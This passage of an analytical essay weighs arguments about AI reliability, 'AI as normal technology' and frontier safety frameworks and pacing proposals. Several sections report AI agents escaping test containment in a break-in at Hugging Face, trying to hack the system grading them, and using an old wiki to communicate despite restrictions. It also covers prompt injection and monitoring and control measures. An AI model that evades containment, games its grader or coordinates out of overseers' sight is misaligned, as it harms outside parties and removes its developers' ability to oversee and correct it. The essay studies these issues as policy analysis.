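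If *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

The rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. When unsure, one guesses and the other abstains. Under ordinary marking, the guesser can expect 70 points and the cautious model gets 60. With the target at 0.75, the guesser loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and ends up with −20, while the cautious model still gets 60.

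The two models know the same things and differ only in what they do when they don't know an answer. A developer who wants to lead the rankings under ordinary marking should train the one that guesses, so hallucination is partly a matter of incentives. Changing the marking would change what developers train for without requiring a new architecture, but it wouldn't supply missing knowledge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes incentives as amplifying an error rate that also has other causes.

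A deployer can also set the target according to how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong payment does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty should be 99 and the target 99%. An invoice agent would then pass many more bills to the clerk, which is a real but tolerable drawback.

All this assumes that a model can estimate how likely it is to be right and act on that estimate, and researchers are still working on both. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, after an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. A common way to detect hallucinations is to measure how much a model's answers vary when it tries again. Chakrabarti found that this signal was about 30% weaker for fabrications that followed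 an earlier one, so a model that has already stated one falsehood may sound confident when it states another.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Errors do not always compound as the slide suggests. If they did, language models would fail at long mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof joins a language model to a proof-checking program called Lean. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Google DeepMind said some problems took up to three days. Lean verified the proofs, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored them under the contest's rules.

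The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before by fixed rules of logic. If a model finds a valid next step only once in ten tries, its chance of writing 1,000 valid steps in a row without Lean's checks is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If Lean rejects every bad step and the model tries again, the same proof takes about 10,000 tries, provided that no valid step leads to a dead end. The model's errors add computing time but don't make the finished proof any less sound.

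This is strong evidence against the claim that long chains of model reasoning can't be correct, but much weaker evidence that the models are reliable. A system needs to find a proof only once, so a success on the third day can follow any number of failed attempts. AlphaProof's results show that it is capable, but the reliability comes from checking its proofs in Lean. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so people still have to make sure that statement means what they intended.

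LeCun can accept most of this. He told Gamble that language models work well in coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields is largely symbol manipulation. That concession is sensible, but the formula on his slide has no exception for mathematics, so he has in effect given up the general version of the argument.

Marcus can even claim the result as support for his own side. He used AlphaProof to argue for hybrid systems in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). Neurosymbolic AI can fairly be described as a neural network that proposes steps and a logical program that checks them. Much of the quarrel is then about whether "language model" means the whole system or only the part that writes the text. Someone deciding what to deploy has to judge the whole system, and on that question Marcus and the engineers at Microsoft disagree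 less than their rhetoric suggests.

### Work that nothing can check

Outside mathematics and parts of programming, a check as good as Lean is rare. For an invoice agent, ordinary software can confirm that a bill matches its purchase order and that nobody has already paid it, but no program can tell from the documents alone whether a plumber did the job properly. A doctor may learn only weeks later whether a diagnosis was right, and may never learn what a different treatment would have done.

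The usual substitutes are weaker. A second model can review the first one's work, but if both lack the same fact, they may well agree on the same falsehood. Taking the majority answer from several attempts has the same weakness. Arbuzov and colleagues explain that it helps with reasoning errors that vary between attempts but does little about gaps in knowledge, which persist across them. Russinovich and colleagues consider human experts among the best checks available for critical work, but also describe how reviewers tire, miss subtle errors and come to trust a machine too much.

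Some failures aren't random, either. Language models don't reliably separate the material they are reading from the instructions they should follow, so a stranger's email can influence an agent that was only meant to read it. Russinovich and colleagues consider this inherent in current models. Calculations like (1 − *e*)ⁿ are of little use in such cases, because an attacker will look for the inputs on which the agent fails. An agent that fails on one email in a million could fail on every email the attacker sends.

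The sceptics have a good case against trusting a language model by default for work of this sort. Fluent text isn't necessarily true, and fluency is no evidence that it is. A model's record in mathematics also doesn't carry over to tasks that can't be checked in the same way. These are reasons to demand evidence for each use, but they don't show that such evidence could never exist. An agent that must complete 100 unchecked, irreversible steps without a mistake 99.9% of the time needs an error rate of at most about one in 100,000 per step. None of the three arguments shows that a language model can't reach that rate on a particular task, but nobody should assume that one has without measuring it.

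## The view that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They think organisations already tend to demand evidence before relying on AI for dangerous work, and that this will keep its effects gradual. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects.

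*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems gradually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concede part of this. They write that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they wanted to oppose the habit of treating AI as an exception to everything people know about technology.

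### From a new model to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a technology enters society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and adoption then spreads as workplaces, habits and laws change to suit them. The last stage has usually taken decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines.

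They saw a similar pattern in generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, objects to the choice of comparison, because smartphones and search engines became widespread within years. It also objects that a survey of adults misses companies' automated use of AI.

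The central claim is that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, and much less from developing it. If so, institutions have time to step in and several places to do it. A regulator can refuse a licence, a hospital can decline to buy a system, and a company can restrict what its agent may do. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, if a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to £500 at a time, that limit would still apply if the agent's abilities doubled overnight.

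That reassurance depends on the agent being unable to get round the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of losing control into two steps: growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and humans then lose control of that power. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they would prevent the first step by limiting what the systems can reach.

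### How unreliability slows adoption

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complicated models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions during testing were partly based on the doctor's own diagnosis.

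Learning is also slower when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades, because a car has to be fairly safe before anyone lets it practise on a public road. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap", which Kapoor later helped to measure in agents.

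Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the market alone to keep AI safe. Companies in steamboats, mining and meatpacking competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was partly because regulators could revoke licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual adoption to expose systems with the wrong aims. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but it doesn't work for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem.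 Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception, and defences elsewhere can limit the damage. They may be right, but gradual adoption contributes little to these measures.

### What they changed after July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face fitted this account badly because it happened during a test, before the factors that usually slow deployment could take effect. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underplayed how unevenly AI improves, and so underestimated how quickly it could become good at hacking.

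The admission about development and testing matters most. "AI as Normal Technology", the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, had called the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts, arguing that risks come mainly from deployment. It would be more defensible to say that risk begins when a system can affect the outside world, whether or not anyone has released it. The friction that slows adoption in hospitals and factories still limits part of the risk, but not the part that comes from agents inside the companies where AI advances fastest.

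Many people concerned with AI safety saw the break-in as a failure of alignment, and expected worse as agents learn to reason covertly. If they are right, a view that relies on containing AI has a serious problem. Security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with the specialists, and say known methods of control would have prevented the incident. But they also say controlling agents is an unsolved problem, and today's methods will fall behind unless companies invest in better ones. They have noticeably retreated from the claim that staying in control needs no technical breakthrough, though they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

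### The safeguards they want

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that lawmakers should make this clear. A clear rule would settle what developers owe to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that even the vocabulary could make it harder to hold companies accountable. By early November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if investigators concentrate on how "rogue" agents behaved and neglect what managers decided, they risk giving OpenAI a defence.

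Liability applies after harm has occurred. Kapoor and Narayanan also want to change how companies behave beforehand, through standards for how companies are organised, which they consider a key way to control the pace of frontier development. Such a standard might require a named person with the authority to stop a test, or a security team that doesn't report to the people rushing to finish the model. The aim is to ensure that staff use the safety tools they have. They also want funding for research on controlling more capable agents, and for turning existing research into tools that ordinary engineers can use.

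Many of those tools come from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a set threshold, and reversible actions leave time to undo a mistake. A company could give the invoice agent access to the invoices folder but not the whole mailbox, stop it automatically if payments suddenly multiply, and delay large transfers by a day. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect the reviewer to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival.

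They would address other dangers one at a time. They put hacking first because AI agents can do it on their own. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they call for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, and for rewards to people who report flaws. To guard against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Their 2025 essay left out military AI, partly because much about it is classified, but by September 2026 they listed it among the risks that need their own defences.

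Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this approach, which they call resilience, to restricting access to powerful models. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they think restrictions would delay access only briefly and need constant tightening. But resilience needs many public bodies to work well together, and they acknowledge that the US federal government isn't known for this and has done little so far. Weak government is therefore a problem for their own plan as well as for the licensing schemes they oppose.

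### Why they would spend the next dollar on control

Kapoor and Narayanan credit alignment with making chatbots less offensive and discouraging casual misuse. But they think extra money would achieve more if companies spent it on control, meaning external limits on what an agent can do.

A model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may have the same wording whether the email is for honest marketing or fraud. Judging the sender's intentions would require a great deal of private information, and giving the model that information would create new security risks. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud without judging the sender's intentions. This is a strong argument about misuse by people, but it barely applies to a model that itself has the wrong aims.

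Their other reason does apply to unintended aims. If known methods of control would have stopped the July break-in and OpenAI didn't use them, adopting those methods is probably the easiest improvement available. That seems right for now, but the advantage will shrink once companies have adopted the easy measures, because further progress on control will also depend on uncertain research.

One of the main disputes is whether control can keep AI safe without alignment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that it can. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave a reason in a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Very capable AI systems that shared the wrong aims might work together against human control, so people couldn't rely on some of them to guard the others. Narayanan advised assuming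 that every model can escape and copy itself, and building defences that work even if it does. A year later, some of OpenAI's agents used an old wiki site to communicate during tests, despite restrictions. This made cooperation between agents a practical problem, although the agents were not plotting against humanity.

### Whether warnings come early

Kapoor and Narayanan think that much of their view has held up, in particular their continuity hypothesis, which says that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for warning signs to appear while the harm is still small. They argue that the agents' behaviour in 2026 fits this well. People discovered it while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

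Narayanan gave Cotra three reasons for expecting continuity. He thinks progress is gradual by default, and that good measurement can make it more gradual. He also said that without the continuity hypothesis, policy arguments start to resemble a demand for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. This last reason explains why the hypothesis would be convenient for policymakers, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

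Even steady progress can produce sudden harm. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and AI's chance of success at each step rises steadily:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |

People who counted only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a great many, but they would see the danger coming if they also tested each step separately. Narayanan made a similar point to Cotra, that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right measurement. But continuity then depends on people doing that measurement, and in July the company best placed to do it had failed to contain its own agents.

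The 2026 incidents are evidence for the hypothesis, but they are a biased sample, because outsiders hear about agents that leave traces and a more skilful agent might leave none. A warning is also useful only if people act on it, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave.

### Does slow mean normal?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow adoption but argues that this doesn't matter. Slow adoption reflects how institutions work, it argues, and a technology could take decades to spread and still change human life more than any before it. It also disputes that people will wait for proof of good behaviour before giving AI important work, pointing out that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's most capable model for all lawful purposes.

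Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in their 2025 guide. Their core thesis is only that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. They call this "a very weak claim" and note that many readers find it almost tautological. A weak thesis is easier to defend, but it gives less support to their policy advice. Someone can accept it and still want the government to license frontier models. To reject licensing, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the stronger claims that control will keep pace and that warnings will come in time.

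The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but not their view of the dangers, because AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. It never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and these came to be used mainly for defence. But that change was painful, and they expect the current one to be rough for poorly defended hospitals and schools.

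Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, dispute the premise that AI adoption will be slow. Citing the Hugging Face break-in, they argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than anyone can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that regulation can end such races, as it did in mining and meatpacking. But if slow adoption depends partly on government action, it can't also be a reason for governments to do less.

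### What would count against the view

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that language models already forecast better than the typical member of the public, and cites a projection that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Models would refute the forecasting prediction by clearly beating teams of trained forecasters, but not by matching the best humans. It also cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually the more persuasive debater. That is weaker evidence, because people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests.

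Narayanan gave Cotra several other tests of his view. He would doubt that the real world limits the speed of progress if training on games and simulations carried over to messy, open-ended tasks. He would also change many of his views if AI companies started letting AI systems make decisions across the business, including purchases and large transfers of money. If hacking came to favour attackers as AI improved, he would consider where to slow AI down. Kapoor and Narayanan now think such a shift is plausible enough to call for urgent action, though they are not yet certain of it.

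The revised view needs a harder test. If an agent caused serious harm at a company that had properly applied the known methods of control, it would be hard to keep describing such incidents as mainly a security problem. Defenders of the view could still reply that the company's controls must have been inadequate, unless someone had defined adequate controls in advance. The organisational standards that Kapoor and Narayanan propose could provide that definition.

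## The view that layered safeguards and a slower pace are needed

The leading AI developers publish their own definitions of adequate controls in frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer should have in place. Since the summer of 2026, some developers have added that they need more time to build those safeguards. They think frontier models can be safe enough if developers combine several imperfect protections and improve them as fast as capabilities grow.

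They want both because extra layers of safeguards help a great deal, but that benefit shrinks quickly if capabilities outrun them. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous, and each of three independent safeguards has a 10% chance of missing it. All three miss it once in 1,000 attempts (0.1³). If a more capable agent can get past each safeguard half the time, all three fail in one attempt out of eight (0.5³).

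### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks more capable agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his guess, and others with similar access may guess differently. He also points out that milder incidents have happened at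 other companies, including his own.

Amodei still thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense then, because developers would not have known how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show deception and hacking, so researchers can study these faults. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

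His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
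3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that each side complies.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

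### How far other developers agree

Sam Altman of OpenAI and xAI founder Elon Musk supported Amodei within days. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Altman thought AI regulations and standards were "not at a place" to continue. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposed combining joint action by the laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Altman and Amodei therefore agree that developers need governments to help them slow down together.

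Supporters of this view have emphasised different mechanisms. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI-driven progress. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A speed limit would slow even a developer with excellent documentation, while OpenAI's requirement would let that developer proceed as fast as it could write convincing arguments. OpenAI would like this documentation to become full safety cases, but describes that as an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

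Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, and Microsoft, led by Satya Nadella, have adopted frameworks with conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies. But so have Nvidia and Meta, whose chief executives oppose an industry-wide slowdown. A company's promise to halt its own dangerous model is therefore poor evidence of its leader's view on pacing. Google does share one of Amodei's premises, writing in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that some protections are much less valuable to society unless every relevant developer adopts them.

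### How a frontier safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the usual sequence. Hacking is a good example because an OpenAI model has since crossed the highest threshold.

1. Set a capability threshold. OpenAI considers how AI might cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is High for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.
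2. Test the model. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores that it sets in advance, and can ask experts to investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since other people may later get more out of the same model.
3. Apply the required safeguards. A High model needs protection against misuse before release, and its weights need protection against theft during development. A Critical model needs safeguards throughout development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
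4. Decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September and announced stronger safeguards for the model's release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI writes that specification and decides whether a model meets it, so the company largely controls how long any halt lasts.

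Frameworks also leave out most of the failures that customers worry about. An invoice agent that paid every bill twice would fall far short of OpenAI's "severe harm", so it would cross no threshold. The frameworks cover deliberate misuse and unintended aims, so a company could follow one perfectly and still sell an unreliable product.

### Where the three frameworks differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same basic structure as the OpenAI and Google frameworks, but the three companies promise different things when a model crosses a threshold.

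| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| What crossing a threshold leads to | Measures that Anthropic plans for itself, plus stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry | Safeguards before release, and at the Critical level during development too | Protection of the weights, and safeguards before release or high-risk internal use |
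| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Google's own governance bodies |
| How rivals matter | The strictest commitments depend on what rivals do | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Google weighs what rivals' models already make possible |

Google has the most developed early-warning system. It sets alert thresholds meant to catch a model before it reaches a critical level, and since April it has also tracked some lower levels of danger. But for misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only before outside release, which would do little about an incident like the one in July. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

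Anthropic has weakened its promises most openly. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a list of measures it expects to take whatever others do and a list of stricter recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

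OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must announce the change, show that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition leaves room for a large reduction. If the rival's filters blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 60% and still meet it. Google reasons similarly when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, since one more model may add little danger if equally capable models with few protections are already public.

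Each company's reasoning is sensible by itself, because a filter does less good if attackers can use someone else's model. But together, the three policies let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. This is the best argument for the second step of Amodei's plan, and a reason nobody should treat the present frameworks as firm limits.

### When Anthropic met its own threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. At that rate, two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and efficiency normally each triple in a year, a normal year brings a 9-fold gain (3 × 3), and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

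On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing had changed. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. In August it had reported a less than twofold speed-up. The evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted that Anthropic had met the threshold by then.

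Under its policy, Anthropic should respond with ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them. It had already improved its internal testing for ways around its safeguards, one of the planned measures. The filing added only that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

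The policy does not require a pause at this threshold. Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That condition is hard to meet in a close race. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher, at either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, but reaching it would call for a halt.

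The episode is mildly encouraging about whether thresholds can warn of acceleration early. Because Anthropic's rule counts expected acceleration, the company could act before it was confirmed by benchmark scores, which always come late. The episode is much less encouraging about whether thresholds can slow development. Anthropic concluded that AI was about to double the speed of its progress, but the company's rules called for more research, monitoring and disclosure, not a slowdown.

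### OpenAI's protections from training to release

The July break-in happened during testing, so protections need to begin before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protections for three stages of a model's life.

During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, environments closed off from other systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models train without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. In that time, 1,000 agents each taking one action a second could take up to 35,000 more actions, in addition to any they took before someone noticed the problem.

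The second stage is internal deployment, when OpenAI's own staff use the model. OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. This stage deserves more attention than its small number of users suggests. Anthropic's policy treats the use of AI inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage, because a misaligned model there could influence how the company trains later models and the evidence about whether those models are safe.

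The third stage is release, when OpenAI must also protect against outsiders who want to misuse the model. The Preparedness Framework treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, watching for abuse, or limiting access to people it trusts. For a misaligned model, OpenAI can try to show that the model is incapable of the harm, reliably follows instructions, would be caught by monitors, or lacks the permissions it would need. Filtering users' requests does little to address misalignment, because the user may have asked for nothing wrong.

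These protections respond directly to what went wrong in July. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents that broke out, so a description of better isolation is only a start, and testing is needed to show how well the layers work.

### Whether the companies gain from their own rules

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere. But he objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf compares embedded evaluators without legal powers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He proposes strictly enforced liability for damage such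 as hacking, which he expects would make companies slow themselves down.

Amodei's own wording partly supports Karpf. In his September essay, he promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve the front-runner's lead. But the front-runner would also lose the chance to pull further ahead, so it's not obvious that Anthropic would end up richer.

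Amodei answers more of the objection in his November essay, where he asks for binding law, wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and says that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei on state law and liability. These positions put Amodei closer to Karpf than Karpf's September article suggests. Karpf's reason for distrusting the plan is still a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the details, and to judge each rule by what it would force Anthropic to do that it doesn't already do.

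### Whether rival countries would slow down

TechRadar reports that Beijing called the September proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had made such criticism easier by writing that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made a similar criticism of his June essay, which presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies using export controls against autocracies.

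Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese leaders could reasonably see a request to slow down as a request to stay behind. He can reply that rivals don't need to like each other to share an interest in avoiding disaster. He welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest example of cooperation.

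Whether an agreement could hold depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Suppose each values the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

| | The other side slows | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If each side does better by racing whatever the other does, a promise to slow down is worth little without penalties. If the risk of a disaster for everyone makes racing ahead alone worse than slowing down together, each side prefers to slow down as long as the other does. An agreement then needs reliable inspection more than punishment. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, described this second situation when he told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. He compared it to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough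 for rivals to discuss limits.

A president who calls the dangers a "hoax" is acting as if racing alone were worth 4. As long as either government believes this, the third step of Amodei's plan is probably unachievable. The first two steps could still go ahead, but only as far as the American lead allowed.

### Whether developers would use the time well

A slowdown could delay cures for diseases. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If developers spent the extra time on products, or on preparing to go faster once the limit ended, the delay would harm people without making the models safer.

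A rule like the one OpenAI suggests, which would stop training until the developer had produced the required evidence, deals with this better than a pause of fixed length. A six-month pause ends after six months even if nobody has learned anything. But the rule works only if someone other than the developer can reject weak evidence. Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its policy, where it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

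There is some evidence that developers can do useful safety work to a deadline. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was to match or outdo all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, and Anthropic reached it almost three months early. That was a well-defined misuse problem with a human standard to compare against, whereas no comparable standard exists for showing that a model has the right aims.

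The science is also immature. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the physicist Surya Ganguli says that groups of interacting models pose a different scientific problem from single chatbots, one that researchers have only begun to study. This supports slowing down, but it also suggests that a year or two may be too short.

Amodei's comparison with bacteria may also apply to today's models. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about those of 2026, today's may be too simple to teach them much about a system far more capable than people. He could fairly answer that current models already deceive, hack and work together, as people fear later ones will. His whole case for pacing depends on the assumption that lessons from these models will carry over to much more powerful ones.

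## The view that no existing safeguard is enough

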